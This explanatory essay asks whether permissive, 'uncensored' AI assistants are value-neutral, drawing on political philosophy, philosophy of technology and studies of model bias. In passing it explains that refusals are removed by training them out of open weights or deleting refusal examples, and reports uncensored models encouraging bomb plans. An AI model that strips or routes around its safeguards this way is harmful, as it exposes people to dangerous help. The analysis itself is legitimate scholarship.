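# Is a permissive, no-guardrails AI assistant value-neutral?

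## What is a no-guardrails assistant, and why do people call it neutral?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model trained to answer requests in conversation, together with the app or website around it. Most assistants decline some requests, attach warnings to others, and sometimes suggest something the user did not ask for, such as a crisis line. Guardrails are the training, instructions and filters that produce this behaviour. A no-guardrails or permissive assistant is one whose maker has tried to leave them out, so that it carries out any request.

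Some people who build and use permissive assistants consider them neutral. They say the makers of ordinary assistants impose their own opinions about sex, drugs, politics and risk on every user, while a permissive assistant adds no opinions and leaves each choice to the user. Whether they are right depends partly on what goes into making an assistant.

### How an assistant is made

Developers start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The training text is so mixed that *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) gives the example of one model learning to write news articles, 1990s web code and impassioned forum posts about fictional romances. This makes a base model hard for an ordinary user to control. It has no settled habit of declining anything, since it continues whatever text it gets. Its makers can still limit it by choosing what goes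 into the training text. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from 2026, early research suggests that leaving out material on biological weapons makes a model less likely to give information that someone could use for harm. The user then goes without an answer, as with a refusal, but because the model lacks the information.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example requests paired with replies, and if some of those replies are refusals, the model learns to refuse. In his essay *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, explains that the model learns both when to refuse and how to word it. He quotes an example from the training data of WizardLM, an open model. The request is a puzzle in which the model has to play a spy and hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT"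 in a list of quotations about success. The reply is a refusal, on the grounds that an AI assistant cannot help with illegal or unethical activities, "including espionage". Probably nobody at WizardLM chose that rule, since developers of open models at the time typically collected their example replies from ChatGPT, and those replies reflected OpenAI's limits. The big companies are more deliberate about teaching models to refuse, and Michigan Public describes "legions of workers" who instruct models when and how to do it.

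A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, can add further limits. The Hermes 3 report gives the example of an order to answer everything in pirate speak. A firm that builds a homework helper on another company's model might use the system prompt to rule out dating advice, and the refusal would then reflect the firm's wishes, not necessarily those of the model's maker. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply when OpenAI, the developer and the user want different things.

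The filters come last. They are separate software that checks what goes into or comes out of the model. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes automated systems that monitor for serious misuse and may pass the worst cases to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announces a new detection tool, along with interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help.

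A refusal may come from the model's training, a developer's instruction or a filter, and the user usually cannot tell which. People who call permissive assistants neutral are mostly talking about training.

### What people mean by permissive

The plainest case is the uncensored model. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model processes text, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals out or remove them. Michigan Public reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, listed over 6,000 uncensored models of one type alone in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. People run these models on their own computers, beyond any company's filters, and the original developers can't see what users ask, so the evidence about how the models are used is anecdotal. Reported uses include pornography and cybersecurity research. A member of a pro-ISIS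 chat room claimed to have used one to research explosives, and police forces may use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

Nous Research, an American developer of open models, takes a different approach with its Hermes series. A Hermes model is supposed to adopt whatever outlook the system prompt describes and then do as the user asks. Teknium and colleagues call Hermes 3 "neutrally-aligned" and say its training data pushes it to follow prompts "exactly and neutrally", unlike commercial models that may refuse on moral grounds. They argue that guardrails belong in the applications people build with a language model, because the model can do very little by itself and gets any power to act from those applications. Guardrails inside the model, they say, would cut off whole lines of thinking in advance. The claim that a model can do very little by itself was easier to accept in 2024 than it is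 now. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for the chatbot Grok cover browsing the web, sending messages and dealing with financial institutions on the user's behalf, though Nous could fairly answer that these abilities still belong to the application.

Nous Research offers neutrality between instructions, as its marketing makes fairly plain. At the launch of Hermes 4, it described the models as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". The model card, *Hermes 4 14B*, instead describes a model "aligned to your values", and the announcement of a later version, *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, uses both descriptions. A model aligned to the user's values still has values, but it is meant to be free of Nous's.

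Even that is a matter of degree. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes RefusalBench, a test made up of 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models typically refuse. Another company's model identifies the refusals. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories where a refusal counts as the good answer: harm to minors, human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, against 17.67 for GPT-4o and 11.34 for GPT-5. Its score is much higher than theirs but still well short of 100, and it depends partly on Nous's choice of the three exceptions.

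Nous Research's *Freedom at the Frontier* reports that the largest Hermes 3 model, given a blank system prompt and the question "Who are you?", answered in the character of a frightened amnesiac. Nous named this "Amnesia Mode" and invited users to explore it. It may be too much to call this character a moral outlook, but it does mean the model's default behavior isn't blank.

The large companies go less far, loosening some limits for some users. Altman says the phrase inside OpenAI is "Treat our adult users like adults." By default, the model should not flirt much, but it should flirt with an adult who asks. It should not give instructions for suicide by default, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character kills himself. OpenAI planned to follow this with an "adult mode" that included erotica, but shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors,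 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Grok is looser, with "sexy" and "unhinged" modes that Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* describes. But SpaceXSI still forbids illegal, harmful and abusive uses, so Grok is permissive only by comparison.

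### Hartford's case for uncensored models

Hartford published his essay because people kept asking how he had made his uncensored versions of WizardLM and similar models. Before explaining how, he gives four reasons why such models should exist. He does not call the models neutral, but people who do usually give the same reasons.

Hartford begins with disagreement about values. He says ChatGPT generally follows American popular culture and American law, with a liberal and progressive political bias, but there are other countries, and other factions within America. He argues that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model. In his view, there is no one correct alignment (his word for the limits and leanings that training puts into a model), and even if there were, it need not be OpenAI's. This is a good pluralist argument against letting a single company set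 the terms for everyone. But it does not show that an assistant can be neutral, because adding a Christian model and a Muslim model increases the number of value-laden assistants.

His next complaint is that refusals block legitimate work. A novelist may need characters who rape, torture and murder, as the characters in *Game of Thrones* do. Erotic role-play is legal. Wondering how a bomb works is very different from building one. The spy puzzle could be another example. He seems plainly right about bad refusals, and users of the mainstream chatbots make the same complaint. It is less clear that this supports removing refusals altogether, because an assistant that refused less often and more accurately would resolve most of the complaint. The bomb question is harder because a curious person and a bomber may type the same words. No gain in accuracy would fully separate them, so whoever sets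 the rule has to decide whether it is worse to refuse the curious person or to help the bomber.

Hartford also argues from ownership. His toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so he thinks the model on his computer should answer when he asks, without "arguing with me". Even if a language model is enough like a knife for the comparison to work, which is a large question, the argument covers only software that a person has downloaded and runs at home. It doesn't extend to users of a company's service, because the company owns the computer that runs the model.

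The fourth reason is technical. Hartford argues that people who want to build their own alignment have to start from an unaligned "instruct" model, meaning one that follows instructions but has no limits of its own. Otherwise they would be building on top of OpenAI's choices. But he also writes that the instruction data teaches the base model to be helpful and to obey the user, and training a model to obey the user already settles whose wishes count. Obedience is therefore a commitment, though Hartford could reply, and may well be right, that it is the smallest one a useful assistant can have and the one that leaves the most room for other people's additions.

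He also concedes that OpenAI's alignment is "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and that it is "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, such as those about bombs and methamphetamine. So he is arguing that people should be able to get an uncensored model if they want one, not that every assistant should be uncensored. He ends by telling readers that they are responsible for the output.

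The makers of permissive assistants have values and are open about them. Cognitive Computations, the group that Hartford founded, lists freedom and "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its core values. Nous Research states on its website that its mission is to advance human rights and freedoms through open models. Their claim of neutrality is therefore interesting only if it is about the assistant rather than its makers.

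### The argument, step by step

The reasoning behind the claim is usually left half-stated. Written out, it goes like this:

1. An assistant that refuses, warns or steers imposes its maker's values on the user.
2. A permissive assistant does not refuse, warn or steer.
3. So a permissive assistant imposes no values on the user.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. Rain makes the street wet, but the street can also be wet without rain if a water main bursts. For the conclusion to follow, premise 1 would have to be that refusing, warning and steering are the only ways to impose values, which is a much stronger claim. An assistant that complies fully with a request to summarise the dispute over abortion still includes some considerations and leaves out others, puts them in some order, and gives each side a name.

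Premise 1 has some merit even in its weaker form. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for uncensoring models, complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. When a handful of companies serve most users, their refusals work somewhat like rules. Still, some refusals have nothing to do with the maker's values, such as the homework helper's refusal to give dating advice, or refusals caused by a strict system prompt that a user wrote for herself.

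Premise 2 is partly a question of fact. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that some uncensored models have a jarringly bubbly persona and would call a plan to build a bomb a great idea. Such a model encourages the user, which is surely a kind of steering, even though it doesn't refuse or warn. One observer's impression is weak evidence of how common this is, but it is enough to show that removing refusals does not by itself make premise 2 true.

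People also use "neutral" to make three different claims: that the assistant contains no values, that it imposes none, and that it respects users by doing what they ask. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

Researchers can measure whether an assistant contains values. They can ask a model the same contested questions before and after someone removes its refusals, many times and in different wordings, and see whether its leanings remain. If the uncensored version still favours one side on taxes or euthanasia, the model's values were not only in its refusals. Hartford seems to have expected this, since he set out to remove "biased answers" as well as refusals. A reader asked in the comments how Hartford could recognise a biased answer, and whether he would just be adding his own bias.

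Finding such leanings would not show that the assistant imposes them. A librarian with strong political opinions imposes hardly any of them if she fetches whatever book a visitor asks for. Showing that an assistant imposes its values would take evidence about users, such as whether their opinions and choices shift after they talk to it, whether they can see which way it leans, and how easily they can change that. The answer also depends on what counts as imposing. If it requires something like coercion, then hardly any chatbot imposes values, even one that refuses requests, because the user can close the window and download another model. If a nudge is enough, then the tone and framing of a compliant answer count too. A defender of permissive design needs a definition under which the ordinary assistant imposes values and the permissive one does not, and it is not obvious that one exists.

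The claim about respect is a moral claim, and no test of a model could establish it. Altman's line about treating adults like adults is a claim of this kind, and a person could fully agree with it while thinking that ChatGPT is full of values. Assessing the claim takes argument about what respect requires and facts about the person asking, including their age, what they understand, what state they are in, and whether the request expresses what they want. A barman who pours a regular his ninth whisky has done what the man asked, but people will disagree about whether that respects him. The builders do not always treat a request as decisive either. Altman does not extend the adult rule to teenagers, and Teknium and colleagues count a refusal as the right answer on suicide and self-harm.

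## What would "value-neutral" have to mean?

Two groups of philosophers have studied for decades what neutrality could mean. Political philosophers ask whether a government can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life, which bears on the claim that a permissive assistant imposes no values. Philosophers of technology ask whether a tool can contain values, which bears on the claim that the assistant contains none.

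### Neutral reasons, neutral results and equal treatment

Political philosophers call a person's view of what makes life worth living a "conception of the good". A monk and a professional poker player have different ones. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Patten distinguishes the ways a government might be neutral between such conceptions.

A policy violates neutrality of justification when the fundamental reason for it is a judgement about the worth of a particular conception of the good. Patten thinks this standard permits too much. Suppose a government has no opinion on whether the majority church's doctrines are true, but makes that church official because it expects citizens to obey a church-backed state more readily. The reason is neutral, yet an official church is one of the clearest examples of non-neutrality. Joseph Raz, a leading critic of state neutrality, made a related objection.

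A policy violates neutrality of effect when it makes one conception of the good more successful than its rivals, compared with some baseline, and nothing offsets the difference. Success can mean winning followers or becoming an easier life to lead. Almost every policy fails this test. Following Will Kymlicka, Patten points out that even the basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to keep followers, and liberals do not apologise for that.

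Patten's own proposal is neutrality of treatment, which requires the government to help or hinder rival conceptions of the good equally, regardless of the outcome. A government that taxes the goods one way of life needs at 15% and those a rival needs at 25% breaches this standard even if nobody changes their habits. A public field that any group can book for any team sport meets the standard, even in a town with many softball players and too few cricketers for a game.

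Suppose Miriam and Leo use the same assistant, which writes sexual material for any adult who asks, without refusing, warning or redirecting. Miriam belongs to a strict religious community and wants to keep sexual talk and images out of her life. Leo writes erotic stories and thinks sexual openness is part of living well.

Whether this policy has a neutral justification depends on why the maker adopted it. "Prudishness is bad for people" is not a neutral reason, but "it's none of our business" and "it sells" are. A ban on erotica can also have a neutral justification, if the maker adopted it only because a payment provider insisted. So both permissive and restrictive assistants can be neutral in this sense, and neither Miriam nor Leo could tell from the replies whether an assistant is neutral.

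The policy is not neutral in effect. Compared with an assistant that refuses, it makes Leo's way of life easier. It does nothing for Miriam's and may make it harder, since she can now get the material her community avoids by typing one sentence into the app she uses for recipes. Refusing would favor Miriam's way of life over Leo's. A defender of permissive design can reasonably say that no assistant passes this test and drop it, but then they can't fault the ordinary assistant for failing it.

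The permissive assistant does best on equal treatment. It writes Leo's story, and it would write Miriam a commentary on Leviticus just as readily. An assistant that attached warnings to Leo's requests and none to Miriam's would be treating him less favourably. Patten also thinks that a government's reason to be neutral is strongest in matters such as religion, sexuality, art and family, and Hartford's complaints about refused novels and erotic role-play involve such matters. This is probably the best support political philosophy offers for permissive design.

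However, an open field that is neutral between softball and cricket is not neutral between people who want to play and people who would prefer a quiet meadow. Similarly, Miriam may want an assistant that will refuse her requests in a weak moment. She can ask it to do so, but an assistant that always follows the latest message will stop refusing as soon as she tells it to. The maker could add a lock that users set in advance, but the assistant would then have a guardrail, even though Miriam chose it.

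It also matters which kind of equal treatment is meant. A government can withdraw, leaving religion to the churches and theatre to the market. It can supply something that nearly everybody needs, as a fire service does when it protects the synagogue along with every other building. Or it can supply different things to different groups, such as a skateboard park for some and squash courts for others. A permissive assistant that writes a story is supplying something, so it is closer to the fire service than to withdrawal, although people who say it adds no opinions make it sound like withdrawal. To treat people equally in this sense, it has to serve everyone about equally well. A model that writes fluent erotica and clumsy biblical commentary serves Leo better than Miriam, even though it never refuses either of them. Hartford's wish for a separate model for every group is a wish for the third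 kind of equal treatment.

### The values underneath neutrality

A government that decides to be neutral needs a reason, and that reason will be a value. Waldron (1998) observes in *Neutrality, Political* that if neutrality rests on equality or individual autonomy, it cannot require neutrality about all values. Thomas Nagel made a similar objection to John Rawls, whose theory of justice imagines people choosing their society's principles without knowing what place they will have in it. Nagel thought this set-up already assumed a liberal, individualistic view, on which the best anyone can hope for is to follow their own path unimpeded. Someone who thinks the best life is one of obedience to God or service to the clan has no reason to consider the set-up neutral.

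Liberals usually admit that neutrality rests on values. They separate principles of right, which cover what people owe each other, from conceptions of the good. Neutrality is itself a principle of right, and it applies only between conceptions of the good. Patten calls it a "downstream" value, meaning that it derives from other values. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden, and that motive would not make it less neutral. Patten himself supports neutrality because he thinks people should have a fair opportunity to live by whatever conception of the good they hold. Waldron suggests that liberals should perhaps accept that their neutrality is quite superficial compared with the values it rests on.

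Makers of permissive assistants can borrow this reply and say that they value people's freedom to run their own lives, so their model doesn't favor one way of life over another. That position is coherent, and it turns Nous Research's talk of human rights and freedoms from an apparent embarrassment into a strength. But makers who take it have to give up the slogan that the assistant has no values behind it.

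They also have to accept the value's limits. Patten holds that a government owes no neutrality to conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination. A man who wants help stopping his wife from leaving the house therefore cannot demand it by appealing to everyone's freedom to run their own life. Elsewhere, Patten treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons can sometimes outweigh. So the liberal argument supports a good deal of permissiveness, but not an assistant that carries out any request.

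### Does a standard for governments fit a company or a hobbyist?

Patten's argument depends on compulsion. He imagines a town that builds an expensive lacrosse facility out of general taxes. Residents who don't care for lacrosse have to pay for other people's hobby, which leaves them less money for their own. A hobbyist who uploads a model for free download forces nobody to pay, and seems as entitled to be partisan as a novelist is. Patten says that the government's reason to be neutral does not apply to individuals in the same way.

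In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view and extend the principles to private AI developers. They offer little argument for this, and they note that American companies have their own free-speech rights.

A large AI company is somewhere in between. Its customers can leave more easily than citizens can, but if three or four firms answer most of a country's questions and have much the same rules, customers may have nowhere very different to go. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann complains that a few companies decide what is acceptable, which is in effect an argument that those companies owe their users something like neutrality. Under that argument, the makers of small uncensored models have no such duty and hardly need to call themselves neutral. They could say that their models offer one outlook among many and that nobody has to download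 them.

### Can a tool contain values?

Another way to defend the permissive assistant is to say that it is only a tool, and that values belong to the people who use tools. Philosophers call this the value-neutrality thesis. Joseph Pitt defended it at length in his 2014 paper "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", and Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

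1. An artifact contains values, in any sense worth arguing about, only if people can identify those values empirically from the artifact.
2. They cannot.
3. So artifacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. Pitt's example is the low bridges over the Long Island parkways. According to Langdon Winner, the planner Robert Moses built them too low for buses to keep Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's question does not depend on it. He asks where anyone can see the racism in the blueprints, which give the bridge's height as one figure among many. He also asks whose values an object would contain. A university football stadium means prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to the players. Engineers' decisions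 do reflect values in a trivial sense, since engineers have to weigh cost against safety, but everyone who makes decisions does something similar.

Miller rejects both premises. An object can embody a value that most people never notice. A city bench with high bars between the seats keeps homeless people from lying down, though passers-by don't notice this. Investigators can still find the value by asking why the bars are there. Under Miller's test, an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain features to perform that function well, and has those features for no other reasonable purpose. The bench passes unless the bars are also there to help old people stand up, so applying the test takes some judgement. Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that values built into objects last. If Winner is right, the bridges kept blocking buses long after American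 opinion had moved against segregation. Published models last too, because a maker who has a change of heart cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees that Pitt is wrong but thinks Miller's replies don't address his mistake. Miller says, for example, that a danger sign needs the right physical properties to promote safety. Pitt could accept that and still insist that the metal and paint are neutral with respect to safety. Heyndels thinks Pitt's real mistake is to treat an artifact as just a physical object with a size, a weight and a colour. An artifact also has a function, which is why a hammer can be a bad one, while a pebble can be bad only if someone wants to use it for something. Ordinary research can study functions. Historians can look for what a designer intended, and social scientists can find functions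 that nobody intended. Heyndels discusses Miller's example of an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Probably nobody at HP wanted that, but the camera still worked against fairness.

Heyndels also points out that Pitt's thesis is that artifacts *cannot* embody values, so a single counterexample refutes it. Many artifacts may still be neutral, so we have to examine the particular one in question. A weaker version of the thesis says that artifacts embody conflicting values that cancel each other out. People might say this of a language model, given how many opinions its training text contains. Heyndels doubts that it makes sense to add and subtract values, or that the sum would always be zero if it did.

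Miller's test suggests that uncensored models have built-in values. Hartford filtered the refusals out of WizardLM's training data so that the new model would do what its user says, which puts the user's wishes above other considerations. He could reply that removing the refusals also gives other developers a clean base to build on, but he wants that base for the sake of pluralism, which is also a value. If anything, his model is a clearer example of built-in values than the original WizardLM, whose refusals were probably accidental. Heyndels would also consider how people actually use the model, but the evidence on that is mostly anecdotal.

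### Decent users and bad results

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, states the neutrality thesis in terms of consequences rather than what is inside the artifact. He says an invention can do harm on balance only if people have "vicious" preferences, which deserve condemnation in themselves, or if decent people use it in ignorance. This version is hard to refute, since even the Nazi gas chambers might count as neutral because nobody without vicious preferences would have built them.

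Morrow's argument against it comes from economics. An invention reduces the money, time or effort it takes to do something, so people do more of it, even though what they want has not changed. Sometimes the combined result is bad for everyone. Industrial fishing boats make it easy for each crew to take a little too much, and no crew gains by holding back alone, so the fish run out. In other cases people harm themselves by favouring the near future. Television makes it so easy to have a pleasant evening that people give up learning an instrument or a language that would have made them happier ten years later.

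An assistant makes many things easier to do. Suppose it can write a tailored job application in ten seconds, and every applicant sends two hundred. None of them is a bad person, but employers can no longer read all the applications they receive. Or suppose someone who hopes to learn French asks for a translation every evening and never learns the language. A permissive assistant won't suggest that she try the first paragraph herself, but neither will most ordinary assistants. Morrow's argument therefore counts against the neutrality of any capable assistant, and only slightly more against that of permissive ones.

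John Danaher, in a commentary for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, doubts that the users are so innocent, since a fisherman who understands overfishing and carries on deserves some of the blame. He adds that if tools can tilt people towards bad results, they can also tilt them towards good ones. Morrow does not conclude that society should control inventors. The effects of an invention are very hard to predict, and fear of punishment would put people off inventing. So even if a permissive assistant is not value-neutral, its maker could still have a decent case for being left alone.

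### How far the toaster comparison goes

Hartford compares a model on his own computer to his toaster, car, lighter and knife. The comparison holds in some ways. He owns the computer, as he owns the knife. A knife-maker is not usually to blame for a stabbing, and someone who publishes a libel written by a model can't reasonably blame the model. According to the model card for Hartford's *WizardLM 33B V1.0 Uncensored*, publishing the model's output is the same as publishing it yourself. But household tools do have some guardrails. Toasters switch off before the bread catches fire, cars sound seat-belt warnings, and many lighters have a catch that small children can't work.

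The larger difference between a model and a tool such as a knife is how much the user decides. Someone slicing a loaf decides where every cut falls, but someone who types "write a bedtime story for my daughter" leaves almost everything to the model, including whether the princess marries, whether the wolf is wicked or only hungry, and whether disobedient children come to harm. The same is true when a man asks whether his mother should move in with him after her stroke. A useful answer has to mention some considerations before others, perhaps his marriage, her wishes, the money or his duty as a son, and it will probably leave a few out. He hasn't told the model which of these matter most, so he didn't choose their order.

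Comparing a model to a knife therefore works better for some requests than for others. If a user asks a model to put a list in alphabetical order, the request fixes the result almost completely. If she asks for advice, the request fixes very little, and the model determines the rest. This is true even if she is responsible for the output, just as a speechwriter chooses the words of a speech that a minister has to answer for.

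Hartford partly concedes the point. In the same model card, he writes that LLaMA, the base model he started from, has "inherent ethical beliefs", which a lighter does not have, and that no model is therefore "truly uncensored". He could still argue that because he owns the model, it should answer him whatever beliefs it has. That argument about who controls the model may be right, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are neutral.

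Danaher says the comparison would also fail if a technology had preferences of its own and acted on them, because its effects would no longer trace back to a person in the usual way. He thought technology was close to that point but had not reached it. Under Grok's terms of service, the assistant may send messages and deal with a bank on its user's behalf, which makes it at least very different from a simple tool such as a bread knife.

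### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue on theoretical grounds that no AI system can fully achieve it. They say neutrality itself affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility. They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate position is still a position, and that doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody can confirm a policy is neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.

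These arguments are not equally good. Liberals already accept the first, and Fisher and colleagues allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for someone who accepts that it rests on values like tolerance. The last shows only that neutrality is hard to verify, and an assistant might be neutral even if nobody can verify it, just as a coin might be perfectly fair. The argument about the moderate position is more damaging to assistants, because a middle position on abortion is still a position, so a model that has to address the subject cannot be neutral by taking one.

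Fisher and colleagues argue on technical grounds that a model picks up the leanings of its training text and of the people who rate its answers. Its answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a model that was neutral on average could still be slanted in a particular conversation. These arguments apply to a permissive assistant as much as to any other. They count against perfect neutrality, which is perhaps more than anyone needs. Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and describe eight ways of getting closer to it.

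| Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Users go without information they may need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | It offers related facts but no direct answer | The reply can confuse, and a stray fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
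| Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The slant can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | It responds in the same way whoever is asking and whichever side the topic concerns | It ignores what a particular user wants |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own leanings | It can entrench them |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's leanings | The leanings remain |
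| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different leanings compete | Users may get confused, and some of the systems may be unsafe |

The first four concern a single answer, the next three a whole system, and the last one all the systems in use. It may surprise a defender of permissive design to find refusal at the top. But an assistant that declines to say which candidate is better is being neutral in a perfectly ordinary sense, much as a civil servant is. A permissive assistant gives up that option. (Refusals can also be partisan, as Fisher and colleagues point out, if the assistant declines to discuss only one side.)

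Reflective neutrality comes closest to what Nous Research means by a model "aligned to your values". Fisher and colleagues score each method on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning the user's control over what they get. Refusal and reflective neutrality both do well on clarity. Refusal also does well on safety and fairness, and reflective neutrality on usefulness and user agency, so choosing between them largely means deciding which of those qualities matter more.

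They also put political questions and 30 highly harmful questions to several models, which are now old, and used GPT-4o to classify the replies. GPT-4o refused all 30 harmful questions and offered several viewpoints on 99.3% of the political opinion questions. DeepSeek's R1 refused only 17% of the harmful questions and took a side on about 21% of the opinion questions. Meta's Llama 3.3 was in between, refusing 70% and taking a side on 8%. This is weak evidence, partly because GPT-4o classified its own replies and the models differed in many ways besides their refusals. But if fewer refusals made for more neutral answers, the models that refused less should have taken sides less often, and they took sides more often.

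### Asking both sides

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a measurable standard. Researchers would take several possible answers to a controversial question and ask people on each side whether each answer fairly includes their view, even if they dislike it or would have written it differently. Among the answers that all sides approve at equal rates, the neutral one is the answer with the highest rate. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval".

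Suppose 90% of one side and 30% of the other approve of the first answer, 55% of each side approve of the second, and 20% of each side approve of the third. The second wins. If the sides are the same size, more people approve of the first, but it loses because its approval is lopsided.

Stray rejects the simpler standard that an assistant should never change anybody's political views, because a model trained to leave every opinion unchanged would have to hide good arguments, or even lie. The worry behind that standard is real, since he reports an early 2024 experiment in which conversations with several models moved people towards voting for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. He also rejects the standard that an assistant should stick to the facts, because a careful selection of true facts can mislead as much as a falsehood can. Maximum equal approval allows people to change their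 minds, provided that both sides think the presentation was fair.

The method is modelled on Wikipedia's policy of a neutral point of view, and it has the same problem of deciding who counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold, or that have consequences for many people, but he is unsure how much room to give a flat-earther. Drawing that line takes a value judgement. On very bitter questions, even the best available answer may not be very good. Stray asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. He expected the answer that set out arguments on both sides to do best, but thought that perhaps only 20% of each side would approve of it.

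In Patten's terms, this is closest to neutrality of treatment, since the test is whether an answer accommodates each side equally, not which side gains from it. A permissive assistant could pass that test by giving a balanced answer to an open question about Gaza, and still write a fiercely one-sided essay for a user who asked for one. But removing refusals would not produce the balanced answer. That would take a lot of deliberate shaping, and the assistant's selling point is that nobody has shaped it. A developer would have to survey people, or train a second model to predict what they would say, and then train the assistant towards answers that both sides accept.

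### What a permissive assistant could still claim

Neutrality of justification is the easiest kind to claim, because the maker only needs a neutral reason for designing the assistant as it did. Users mostly have to take the maker's word for what that reason was, and a restrictive company may have an equally neutral reason for its rules.

Equal treatment is worth more to users. A maker can apply the same rule to Miriam's requests and Leo's, and can test whether the model serves them about equally well. If the maker also trains the model to give answers that both sides of a dispute consider fair, the assistant has a good claim to be neutral on that dispute. A model that adopts each user's outlook is neutral in a weaker sense, between users but not between views, and only to the extent that it drops its own outlook when a user tells it to.

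Only a market as a whole can be diverse. A permissive model can add to that diversity without being neutral, as another newspaper can, but only if it differs from the models already available. Fisher and colleagues reported that most models leaned liberal, and an uncensored copy of one of those adds very little variety if it leans the same way.

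## Does removing refusals remove a model's values?

Removing an assistant's refusals removes some of its values. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as replies that "embed moral and ethical judgments", and this seems right. An assistant that writes recipes but declines to write erotica probably does so because of somebody's view about sex. But a permissive assistant is free of values only if all its values were in its refusals.

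In this section, a model has "values" if it keeps favouring one side of a contested question, whether or not it believes anything.

### What training leaves unchanged

Developers often finish an assistant by rewarding it for good answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for what this does to a model in the ideal case:

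trained probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

The base probability is how likely the model was to give a certain answer before this training, and the reward is a score for that answer. β sets how much the reward counts, exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. The developer wants the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for moving the model away from where it started. The formula is the solution to this trade-off, though real training only approximates it.

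Suppose people ask a base model whether to take a good job abroad or stay near their parents, and it recommends the job 70% of the time and staying 30%. The developer has no preference and gives both answers a reward of 2, with β set at 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(2), which is about 7.4, gives 5.2 and 2.2. Dividing both by their total brings them back to 70% and 30%, so the model still favors the job. To get an even split, the developer would have to give staying a reward about 0.85 higher than the job's.

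*Value Drifts* (2025) reports something similar in a real model. The researchers first trained a small Llama model on example replies, then on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Its stances on abortion and three other topics hardly changed in the second stage with either of two popular datasets and any of three training methods. Perhaps few of the comparisons in those datasets concerned abortion, which would make the training similar to the example of equal rewards.

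The stances that remained came from the example replies, so models like Hartford's uncensored WizardLM may have inherited stances the same way. If its examples came from ChatGPT, deleting the refusals left in place any slant in ChatGPT's other answers, except where Hartford managed to delete that too.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

The reward in the formula usually comes from a reward model, because people can't score millions of answers by hand. Developers make a reward model by training an existing language model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Christian and colleagues wanted to know whether reward models inherit leanings from the language models they are built from.

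The researchers gave ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the questions asked about good things and half about bad ones. Each model scored every entry in its vocabulary as a possible answer. The researchers then checked how highly each model ranked the words on two lists that psychologists compiled. One list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "capability". The other covers communion, meaning relationships with other people, with words such as "love" and "friends".

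On the positive questions, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and models built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized, with averages about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), so the two groups overlapped a good deal. The difference was still visible in the ten top-scoring answers, which included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and about 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama. In earlier work, Christian and colleagues had noticed that, of two reward models from the same developer and based on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

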